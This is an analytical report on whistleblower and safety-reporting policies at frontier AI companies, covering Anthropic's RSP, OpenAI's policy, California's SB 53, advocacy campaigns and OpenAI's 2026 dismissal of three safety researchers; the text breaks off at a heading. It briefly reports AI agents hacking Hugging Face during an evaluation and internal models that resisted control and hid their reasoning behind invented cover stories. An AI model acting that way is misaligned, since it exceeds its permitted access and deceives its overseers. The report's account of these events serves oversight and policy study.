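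OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* considers the federal bill better than California's act because it covers more people and more kinds of disclosure while still protecting employers' legitimate interests. Another federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, is a bipartisan discussion draft released in June 2026. It would ban retaliation against employees who report violations of federal AI laws, but it could also weaken California's protections because it would block for three years any state laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

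*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two sponsors, presents the draft as making leading state rules against retaliation a national standard. But the draft leaves out the duties to notify staff and provide an anonymous channel, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. The forum expects the draft's block on state laws to affect measures such as SB 53 most. It is uncertain whether the block would override SB 53's employment provisions, but California's general whistleblower law would probably survive because the draft exempts laws of general applicability. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judges it harmful overall as written because it would override so many state laws.

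Grassley's bill was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that the current Congress ends in early January 2027, when Democrats take over the majority. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

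## Reporting a broken rule and raising a danger that breaks none

Staff file a noncompliance report to say that the company broke a written commitment, and raise a general safety concern to say that something is dangerous. Either claim can be true without the other. Anthropic broke its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) when it finished a round of evaluations three days late, but the delay posed very little risk to anyone. A company could also run every required test, obtain every approval and still release a model that helps someone commit mass murder.

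A report of a broken rule needs a different kind of proof from a warning about a danger that breaks none. An investigator can check whether a deadline was missed by comparing the policy with the test logs. A claim that a model is too dangerous to release is partly a prediction, and well-informed people can read the same results and disagree.

When a reporting channel is built for broken commitments, the people who run it may reject a general safety concern because no commitment covers it, or downgrade it to an opinion about someone else's decision. Rejection is more likely at Anthropic, whose published procedure AIWI describes as explicitly limited to RSP noncompliance. OpenAI accepts general safety concerns but reviews them without a formal investigation, so it may downgrade them.

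### Five concerns under three sets of rules

The table applies Anthropic's RSP procedure, OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, to five hypothetical concerns. In each case, the person works in California, has a role that SB 53 covers and raises the concern with a recipient the act lists. "Promise" means the company's own promise not to retaliate.

| Concern | Rules | Covered? | Who decides | Formal investigation? | Protection |
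|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team skipped a required evaluation | Anthropic | Yes, if the RSP requires it | The RSO by default | Yes | Promise |
| | OpenAI | Yes | Investigators and a manager if deliberate, otherwise Compliance with experts | Only if deliberate | Promise |
| | SB 53 | Yes, if the framework published under the act requires it | The company or the Attorney General | Expected, with monthly updates | Legal ban on retaliation |
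| A team ran an evaluation but designed it badly | Anthropic | Only if the design breaks a commitment | The RSO by default | Only if it may be a breach | Promise, for reports of a breach |
| | OpenAI | Yes, as a safety concern | Compliance with experts | No, a review | Promise |
| | SB 53 | Only if it breaks the framework, misleads the public or hides a catastrophic danger | The company or the Attorney General | Expected, if covered | Legal ban, if covered |
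| A model shows a danger that no threshold names | Anthropic | Probably not | Nobody under this procedure | No | None under this procedure |
| | OpenAI | Yes, as a safety concern | Compliance with experts | No, a review | Promise |
| | SB 53 | Only if catastrophic | The company or the Attorney General | Expected, if covered | Legal ban, if covered |
| The company lawfully weakened its framework | Anthropic | Only if it skipped a step in making the change | The RSO by default | Only if it skipped a step | Promise, for reports of a breach |
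| | OpenAI | Yes, if the change could lead to harm | Compliance with experts | No, a review | Promise |
| | SB 53 | Only if the result is a catastrophic danger | The company or the Attorney General | Expected, if covered | Legal ban, if covered |
| Leaders plan a release that staff think unsafe, though it meets every rule | Anthropic | No | The chief executive and the RSO, who approve Risk Reports | No | None under this procedure |
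| | OpenAI | Yes, as a safety concern | Compliance, which may refer it to senior leaders or a board committee | No, a review | Promise |
| | SB 53 | Only if catastrophic | The company or the Attorney General | Expected, if covered | Legal ban, if covered |

Anthropic's unpublished policies may cover some of the concerns that its RSP procedure leaves out.

A skipped evaluation is the simplest case, because its results will be missing from the logs. At OpenAI, though, the type of inquiry depends on whether the team skipped the evaluation deliberately, and the reporter may not know that.

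A bad test is harder to report, because the company can point out that the test was completed. Suppose a team ran the required biological weapons evaluation but gave the model no tools and only one attempt at each question, so it scored lower than a determined user could make it score. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to putting "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, so a researcher reporting the test would have to argue that this effort was not significant. OpenAI's policy is clearer, because it lists gaps in launch processes and in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) as safety concerns. The researcher's case under SB 53 would be stronger if the company had published the low score as evidence of safety, since that could be a materially misleading statement.

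Suppose a new model could persuade thousands of people to hand over their savings. The RSP has no threshold for fraud. Anthropic's compliance framework might have a relevant rule, but the RSP procedure does not cover that framework. OpenAI's examples of safety concerns include features that could enable fraud. SB 53 would protect a warning about the model only if the harm could reach the act's threshold in a single incident, and thousands of separate thefts might not count as a single incident.

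A company can also remove a rule before anyone breaks it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. An employee could report that an approval was missing, but not that the new policy is weaker. An OpenAI employee could escalate a similar change as a safety concern, though Compliance might well find that it was a policy decision made by the right people.

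All three sets of rules have limits when applied to the planned release. OpenAI warns staff that it may not resolve every safety concern to their "complete satisfaction". Its policy protects people who refuse to take part in misconduct, but a release that meets every rule is not misconduct, so an engineer who refuses to work on it may not have that protection. SB 53 offers legal protection if the engineer has reasonable cause to expect catastrophic harm, but its penalties apply to failures such as ignoring a published framework. The Attorney General could receive the engineer's warning but could not use those penalties against a dangerous release that broke none of the act's rules.

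### How a new framework changes what staff can report

Because companies write their own safety frameworks, they can change what counts as noncompliance. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy had some specific rules on testing, such as spending 1% of compute on drawing out a model's abilities. In October 2024 the company replaced them with more general requirements, explaining that specific methods may become outdated as research advances. One new requirement was to match the effort expected of potential adversaries. Anyone with the records could check whether the company had followed the 1% rule, but checking the new requirement takes a judgement about what an adversary would do.

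In May 2025 Anthropic changed its current security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. An engineer who discovered that a skilled colleague could steal a model's weights might previously have been able to report a breach of the standard, but after the change could raise the discovery only as a general safety concern. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft and that those who could did not significantly affect the risks the standard addressed.

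Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), released in February 2026, separated the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes which commitments became recommendations. One is RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop governments from stealing model weights. The old RSP required it for more capable future models, but the new one only recommends it to the industry. If Anthropic builds such a model with weaker security, an engineer can still object but cannot report the missing standard as a breach of the policy.

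Anthropic also used to promise that, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would make an "affirmative case", a written argument that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3 removed both the promise and that threshold. Anthropic now recommends that the industry make a similar argument, but only at a much higher level of capability.

The old commitments were weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that the first RSP let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. The second version broadened this exception to cover a competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. An employee who reported a missing safeguard under the old policy might therefore have been told that the exception applied.

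Version 3 also gave staff new things to report. It requires Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard is clearly better and costs no more to implement, so a security engineer could report that nobody had tried. The change may also make the company more honest about its models' capabilities. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it.

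Changes to definitions can matter as much as changes to commitments. In July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for models that automate AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to at least double the pace of progress. The company clarified that a model would not meet this test if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. A researcher who measures AI's contribution against a world without those tools could sincerely believe that Anthropic had crossed the threshold when, under the policy, it had not. Crossing the threshold can trigger a compulsory outside review or a delay in development, so the definition also affects when those duties apply.

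Some critics considered version 3.0 itself a violation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. An Anthropic employee replied to similar criticism that updating a policy is completely different from violating it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post defending the change, argues that Anthropic could always revise the RSP, but concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself.

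For reporting purposes, the employee was right, because the RSP has always allowed revisions. The critics' complaint is about trust. Someone who joined Anthropic because of its commitment to pause may feel misled but has no breach to report. Williams and Freund found the justification for the change largely persuasive, but noted that Anthropic had failed to correct the impression that its commitment was binding.

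A large developer can revise the framework it publishes under SB 53, which changes what counts as a violation of that framework, but it cannot change the act's definition of catastrophic risk. An employee with reasonable cause to fear such a risk therefore keeps the same legal protection for reporting it, however weak the framework becomes.

### Staff concerns in 2026 that broke no clear rule

The largest group of staff to raise a concern publicly in 2026 did so in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. All the signatories worked at companies building frontier models. There were 1,134 of them that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 when Willison (2026) described the letter in early August.

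The signatories urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down if necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They were not reporting a violation, and no compliance team could have given them what they asked for. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement among AI developers that a slowdown may be necessary but is too risky for any company to do alone.

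Some of the companies' leaders signed the letter too, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so the signatories did not need an internal channel to get their leaders' attention. Both companies then endorsed the letter, as Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Signing in such a large group probably also gave junior staff some protection, but this may not extend to someone who later criticises a particular decision by their employer.

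Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, acted alone. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and, in a thread on X, accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI.

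Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would eventually force companies to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. By that account, he had no obvious breach to report. He would also have struggled to use SB 53, because it covers specific and substantial dangers, and his warning was about where the whole industry was heading. The act also does not protect posts on X.

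Coxon also objected to who was making the decisions. He wrote that the final stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). OpenAI's safety procedure is for checking whether the right people at the company are deciding, so it could not resolve his doubt that any company should decide alone.

Senior colleagues agreed with much of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence, according to Queally (2026). Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, and Amodei had written the day before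 that pacing did not mean halting training. An internal report would probably have contained little that Anthropic's leaders did not already believe, and they disagreed with Coxon about what to do.

In November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for it. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal and whether to train new ones at all. Some feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

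Both companies replied that they were willing to slow down. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work. It also said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

An employee might be able to raise part of this concern as a noncompliance report at Anthropic, because the RSP covers some internal models as well as released ones. If Anthropic determines that an internal model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. An employee could report a missed deadline, but could not use the procedure to argue that the published analysis was too optimistic unless they thought it was knowingly misleading.

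It is not publicly known whether Coxon used an internal reporting channel before he resigned, or whether any of the staff behind the November report did. The debates Mills describes suggest that at least some people had raised their doubts in ordinary discussion. Those who then spoke to a journalist took a risk, because OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosures to the media as misconduct. An employee could therefore face a formal investigation for telling a reporter about a danger that would get only a review if raised internally.

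### The arguments over separate tracks

There are good reasons not to treat every safety concern like an allegation of misconduct. An investigator can determine whether someone skipped a test, but cannot substantiate Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction. The threat of an investigation might also discourage researchers from putting their doubts in writing.

A broad channel could also receive too many reports. More than 1,200 people signed "Pacing the Frontier". If a tenth of them had each filed a report about the pace of development, a small compliance team might have taken longer to notice one report about a skipped biological weapons test. Grouping similar concerns and handling specific allegations first would reduce this problem.

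However, separate tracks can give the most serious concerns the weakest procedure. At OpenAI, deadlines apply to reports of harassment but not to a report that a model might help kill thousands of people. A risk that is hard to judge may justify a different kind of inquiry, but that inquiry should still have a timetable.

Another objection is that Compliance can close a safety concern by finding that the appropriate people made the decision, without addressing an employee's concern that those people misjudged the evidence.

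Relying on noncompliance reports also rewards vague commitments. A company that promises "significant effort" gives its staff less to report than one that promises a particular test by a particular date. Companies may have other reasons for writing general rules, and Anthropic has given plausible technical ones. Still, a company with few noncompliance reports may be keeping its promises, or it may have made few precise ones.

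Open debate, the usual alternative to a formal channel, works better for people with more influence. Leading researchers have unusual influence over company policy, according to an Axios report described in International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), and some have publicly criticised their employers' decisions. Competition for talent has pushed some of their pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. A contractor who tests models for an hourly wage has far less influence and a greater need for a formal channel.

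Separate tracks for broken rules and safety concerns are therefore reasonable if staff who raise a safety concern can get a real answer. OpenAI's process at least gives staff a way to raise a danger that breaks no rule. Anthropic's published procedure does not, which is a more basic gap, though its unpublished policies may partly fill it.

### Ways to handle a lawful danger

Direct access to the board would help employees concerned about a decision by senior executives. Anthropic provides part of this access outside its reporting procedure. It solicits internal feedback on each Risk Report, and after the chief executive and the RSO approve the report, they must share that feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A researcher can use this process to tell directors that a model is unsafe without alleging that anyone broke a rule.

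This route has limits because Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every new model, and the directors see the feedback after the executives have made their decision. The RSP also does not specify whether the board receives the original comments or a summary, or whether staff can comment anonymously. Anthropic could fix much of this by letting staff send a written objection to the board before a major release. Directors could not judge every technical dispute themselves, so they would need a way to choose which objections to pursue, such as prioritizing those that several qualified people support.

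They would also need advice from someone who did not work on the release. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of Risk Reports are a useful model. Reviewers must have relevant expertise, the trust's approval, and no financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with its main claims. The trust can request a review of all or part of a Risk Report.

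A staff concern could be a good reason for the trust to request an outside review, but the RSP gives employees no formal way to ask for one. Thirty days would also be too long if the release were next week, and Anthropic does not have to follow a reviewer's advice. The company describes outside review as an experiment because there are no well-established organisations for this work. According to Huo, Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would give outside evaluators more access. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed weeks later urged it to keep working with such groups.

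An easier improvement would be to require the company to answer in writing when an employee objects to a release, before the release if possible. The answer would state who made the decision, what evidence they considered and why they rejected the objection. This would give the employee something specific to appeal against, and give directors or a court a record if the danger later became real, though it would not guarantee a good decision.

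Companies can also turn some matters of judgement into steps that staff can check. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require board approval to deploy any model above a certain level of capability. An employee could then report a missing approval. The board might still approve a dangerous model, so staff would also need a way to challenge the decision itself.

Broader legal protection from retaliation, such as the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would help the person who gives the warning. But it would not oblige anyone to assess the warning, so it would not replace an outside opinion or a hearing before the board.

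None of these changes would have satisfied the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier", because their concern was the whole industry. Anthropic argues in the RSP that the best way to implement its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. If governments required such oversight, an engineer who found that a model's security fell short of the required standard could report a violation, whereas today they may have only a concern to raise.

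## The campaigns to publish and strengthen the policies

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to let staff warn about dangers without fear of punishment. A year later, AIWI started a campaign to get the companies to publish their policies. The Future of Life Institute now scores those policies in its AI Safety Index.

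### The "Right to Warn" letter

Eleven of the signatories had worked at OpenAI, including Daniel Kokotajlo. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked there. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. Ordinary whistleblower law offered little help, because it covers illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

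- not to make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity or similar benefits
- to provide a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former staff can take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets
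- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

In the fourth principle, the signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it before going public. A company that built one could therefore expect to hear about most problems before the press did.

OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). DeepMind did not immediately comment. The hotline met only part of the second principle, because it sent reports to OpenAI but not to a regulator or an independent organisation.

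Companies have since made more progress on the first principle than on the fourth. OpenAI had already released most former staff from their non-disparagement terms, and Anthropic later added a similar commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Meta, however, still enforces a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams. On the fourth principle, OpenAI's current policy lists leaking to the media as misconduct, and the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic no points on protection for responsible disclosure to the media.

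### What a verifiably anonymous process would require

A reporter has to trust a company's promise not to identify them. To make anonymity verifiable, the company would have to let staff, or an expert they trust, check what the reporting system records and who can read those records. The system would also have to work without a company login, because the signatories wanted former employees to be able to use it.

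A regulator who receives an anonymous warning about an OpenAI model needs some assurance that it came from someone who has worked at OpenAI. An intermediary could check the person's employment documents and pass on the report without their name. The reporter would then be anonymous to the regulator but would have to trust the intermediary.

Each of the three recipients would need different arrangements. Reports to the board would have to reach directors without executives filtering them first. Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates on reports, and OpenAI's Compliance team may refer a concern to a board committee, but both companies usually handle a report before the directors see it. Reports to regulators would require an agency with the authority and expertise to act. California's Attorney General can now receive warnings about catastrophic risks, but the state's frontier AI law, SB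 53, protects only some of the staff who might send them.

The independent organisation would be the hardest part to arrange. It would need experts who can judge technical claims and secure storage for confidential material. The company would also have to agree that employees can send material there without breaching their contracts, which means giving up some control over who sees its secrets.

AIWI runs a limited service of this kind called Third Opinion. AIWI says insiders can use it to anonymously ask questions of independent experts they help choose, without revealing confidential information. An engineer could ask whether a type of safety test is adequate but could not show the expert the company's results. The service can therefore help someone decide whether a concern is serious, but it cannot investigate the concern.

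### The "Publish Your Policies" campaign

AIWI launched its campaign in July 2025 at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill. Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl, two former technology entrepreneurs, lead the organisation, which began in 2024 and was formerly called OAISIS. The campaign covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. In a press release, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) urged the companies to act before another scandal, noting that OpenAI had published its policy only after the row over its exit agreements.

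More than 30 organisations and experts supported the campaign at its launch, according to AIWI. They included Transparency International, the National Whistleblower Center and The Signals Network from the whistleblowing field, and Encode and the Future of Life Institute from AI policy. Stuart Russell, who had endorsed the "Right to Warn" letter, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig also signed.

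The campaign rates companies on three levels of transparency. AIWI describes the criteria for each level as examples.

| Level | What the company makes public | Example criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minimal information | A statement that a policy exists, a general promise not to retaliate, contact details |
| 1 | The policy | The full text, including who and what it covers, how investigations and appeals work, deadlines, guarantees of independence, rights to report externally, and a statement that staff can enforce their rights |
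| 2 | Evidence of how well the system works | Numbers of reports and their outcomes, retaliation complaints, the share of reports that are anonymous, reporters' satisfaction, staff awareness and trust, results of regular reviews |

AIWI asks every company to reach at least Level 1. For Level 2, it warns that a low number of reports is not necessarily a good sign, since staff may not know about the channel or may be afraid to use it. It also suggests publishing the share of people who reported concerns and later left the company, which could reveal retaliation that nobody formally complained about.

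AIWI stresses that it rates only openness. A company could reach Level 1 with a poor policy, or Level 2 with figures showing that many people who reported concerns suffered retaliation.

In practice, AIWI does not fully separate openness from quality. One of its Level 1 criteria is a clear statement that the policy creates rights individuals can enforce, so a company that openly told staff its policy created no such rights would not meet that criterion. AIWI also places OpenAI at Level 1, although AIWI's review found that OpenAI's policy neither explains appeals nor establishes that staff can enforce its promises. Level 1 therefore seems to mean little more than that a company has published its main policy.

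The campaign's public table is also out of date. In June 2026 it still showed "No" for Anthropic at Level 1, and the accompanying text described OpenAI as the only company to have published. This is probably an oversight, not a judgement that Anthropic's publication was too limited to count, because AIWI had reported that publication in December 2025, announced a change in the company's transparency level and reduced to four out of six its count of companies that had not published. "Partial" would be more accurate than "Yes" or "No", because Anthropic published only its procedure for breaches of the RSP.

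### How the AI Safety Index scores whistleblowing

The Future of Life Institute assesses whistleblowing with three indicators. The first two are how much of its policy a company publishes, on a scale similar to AIWI's, and the quality of that policy. The third is the company's culture and track record, including past cases, non-disparagement agreements, and safety-related leaks or resignations. The institute recommends giving evidence from the past 24 months twice the weight of older evidence, so that companies get credit for reforms.

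The institute measures quality by scoring 29 items from 0 to 10, sorted into five groups. It took most of the items from the EU whistleblower directive, the ISO standard and guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, and added some specific to AI. A company gets zero for any item on which the institute found no information, so a low score can mean either a weak policy or an undisclosed one.

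A panel of experts then grades each company's governance as a whole, so whistleblowing has no letter grade of its own. The grade also reflects the company's legal structure, and each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The table shows the results of the index's fourth edition, from July 2026.

| Developer | Governance grade | Policy quality (out of 10) | Channels and coverage | Protection | Investigation | Monitoring and quality control | AI-specific terms |
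|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 5.7 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| OpenAI | C | 5.4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Google DeepMind | C- | 5.6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Meta | D+ | 4.7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | F | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | F | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | F | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

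The top three quality scores are too close to support a ranking. The overall score gives each group equal weight, so the four AI-specific items together count as much as the eight on channels and coverage. If all 29 items counted equally, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would each score between 5.8 and 5.9. The wider gap between their governance grades probably reflects other things, such as company structure, openness and track record.

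Every leading company is weakest at checking whether its reporting system works. None scored points for measuring the system's effectiveness, having it independently certified, or watching for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation. Meta's score of 2 for monitoring and quality control comes entirely from its training programmes.

Some individual scores are questionable. OpenAI received zero for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy describes how investigators can ask an anonymous reporter for more information, and AIWI had listed this as a strength of the 2024 policy. OpenAI also received full marks for giving feedback within three months, even though its deadlines do not apply to AI safety concerns. These errors would partly cancel out, but they show that a difference of a few tenths of a point means very little.

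Google scored higher than OpenAI for a policy that outsiders cannot read, because the institute relied on Google's own survey answers. The index penalises secrecy, mainly through a separate transparency indicator, but a company can still earn a good quality score by describing its policy favourably in a survey.

Reviewers found that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies, but the evidence on track records is also uneven. Google's record includes a sales employee's claim of retaliation. The institute notes that a British employment judge later dismissed the claim. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect later events.

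The index and the AIWI campaign are closely connected. AIWI supported the institute's research on policy quality, and the institute signed AIWI's call for publication. Two of the seven panel members, Stuart Russell and Encode's founder Sneha Revanur, also have ties to the campaign. Agreement between AIWI and the index is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected reviewers, though these ties do not make the scores unfair.

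### What the campaigns changed

The main events came close together:

- **October 2024:** OpenAI published its first policy, four months after the "Right to Warn" letter.
- **July 2025:** The Future of Life Institute called on companies to publish their policies, and AIWI launched its campaign.
- **September 2025:** California's governor signed SB 53.
- **Late 2025:** Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it planned to share more of its policy publicly "in the near future".
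- **2 December 2025:** Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to publish, and the company did so by 18 December.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 took effect.
- **12 January 2026:** OpenAI published its revised policy.

Anthropic published its policy within five months of the campaign's launch, but AIWI was not the only source of pressure. From January, SB 53 required Anthropic to have an anonymous channel and tell covered staff about their rights, so the company probably had to review its procedures that autumn anyway. SB 53 does not require companies to publish a whistleblower policy, but Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives publishing one online as an example of a healthy risk culture. Anthropic's survey answer shows that it had already planned to disclose more, but not when or why it decided to.

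There is clearer evidence that SB 53 influenced OpenAI's revision, because the new policy refers to the act and links to the Attorney General's reporting page. OpenAI also says it started the revision before AIWI's feedback arrived. But the act does not require some of the changes, such as acknowledging a misconduct report within two business days or checking for retaliation after some cases close. AIWI's feedback may have contributed, since it had criticised the lack of any commitment to keep reporters informed. Both practices are also common in human resources, and only OpenAI's earlier drafts could show which changes came after AIWI's comments.

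The same campaign also targeted Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral, but none had published a full policy by June 2026, even though SB 53 applies to Google and xAI too. Early that year, The Information had suggested that OpenAI's update could pressure competitors to follow. Meta did announce a new procedure for reporting catastrophic risks, but its description repeats SB 53's phrase "specific and substantial danger", which suggests that the law influenced it more than the campaign did. xAI removed its public promises to whistleblowers at the end of June.

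We can't isolate the campaign's effect, because only two companies have published their policies and both were under several pressures at once. But at least one AI company took the campaign seriously enough to send AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over it, Koch told Transformer. He would not name the company because AIWI was still trying to work with it.

### The debate over whether publication matters

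Most companies that keep their policies private have not explained why in detail. Google DeepMind and xAI gave no reason in their late 2025 survey answers. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish.

The fullest defence of keeping these policies secret is still one that an Anthropic employee made in 2024, in comments on a post by Anthropic. The employee argued that practice matters more than a policy's text and that publishing has drawbacks. The critic who had asked for more detail partly accepted this and mostly withdrew their suggestion that a secret policy is probably a bad one, reasoning that companies get too little credit for publishing good policies. Another participant doubted that publishing was a serious risk, since the worst likely outcome was that a few people would criticise a good policy unfairly.

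AIWI agrees that a well-written policy does not guarantee good practice, which is why it wants companies to reach Level 2. If practice matters most, figures on reports, outcomes and retaliation would be more useful than the policy. The employee's argument is therefore a better reason for publishing more information than for publishing none.

AIWI answered the objection about the work involved in *Call on AI companies*, a forum post from the day after the launch. It argued that publishing a policy should not take much work, and that if it did, the policy may have needed improvement. It also argued that these policies contain procedures and legal guarantees, not trade secrets. Companies in other industries already publish theirs, including the chip-equipment maker ASML, the brewer Heineken and the bank ABN Amro.

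This is mostly convincing, since a company can review a short policy for release fairly quickly. Legal risk may be a more serious objection. Employees, regulators and journalists can quote a public promise against the company that made it, and AIWI's request for enforceable rights would increase that risk. Greater accountability is one of the campaign's aims, but it gives company lawyers a reason to resist.

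AIWI also suggested that a company's silence without a compelling reason may indicate how reliable its system is. Anthropic is a counterexample, because it kept its procedure private for more than a year and a half, but after publication the Future of Life Institute gave the policy the highest quality score in the index.

The research that AIWI cites is stronger evidence for having a good reporting system than for publishing the policy. A 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies found that companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. This is a correlation, and it concerns how often staff used the channels, not whether the company had published its rules. AIWI links publication to use by arguing that publishing the policy helps staff understand and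 trust the system, based partly on interviews with AI insiders who lacked that understanding and trust.

More directly, publication lets outsiders check claims about a policy. AIWI wrote in its forum post that it had good reason to believe several companies' policies violated the EU whistleblower directive, and offered to share details privately. If the policies were public, anyone could check that claim.

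Readers of a published policy can also see what the company removes from it. For example, OpenAI left the explicit ban on identifying anonymous reporters out of its 2026 policy. If Google removed a similar protection from its internal policy, probably only its staff could notice.

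## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three AI safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers said they had done their jobs within the norms of the time, and accused OpenAI of using those rules as a pretext to punish them for their safety work and their contact with outside researchers.

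### The weeks before the dismissals

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI gave two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, six days to investigate, and critics complained that the groups had too little time and access, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). METR published its report in late August.

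On 12 September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which would give the company time to fix problems before an assessor published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). At the end of the month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

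The dismissals came two days after the accord, according to the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). Koch, who helps lead AIWI, and his co-authors, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. The timing is weak evidence by itself, because a company can welcome evaluators and still require staff to share information with them only through approved channels, and because OpenAI's investigation of the three may well have begun before the accord.

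The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals. OpenAI told the newspaper that the three researchers had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Early reports said they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, which OpenAI did not name. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wrote that the company appeared to be firing whistleblowers and that he would demand an explanation.

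### What the researchers say happened

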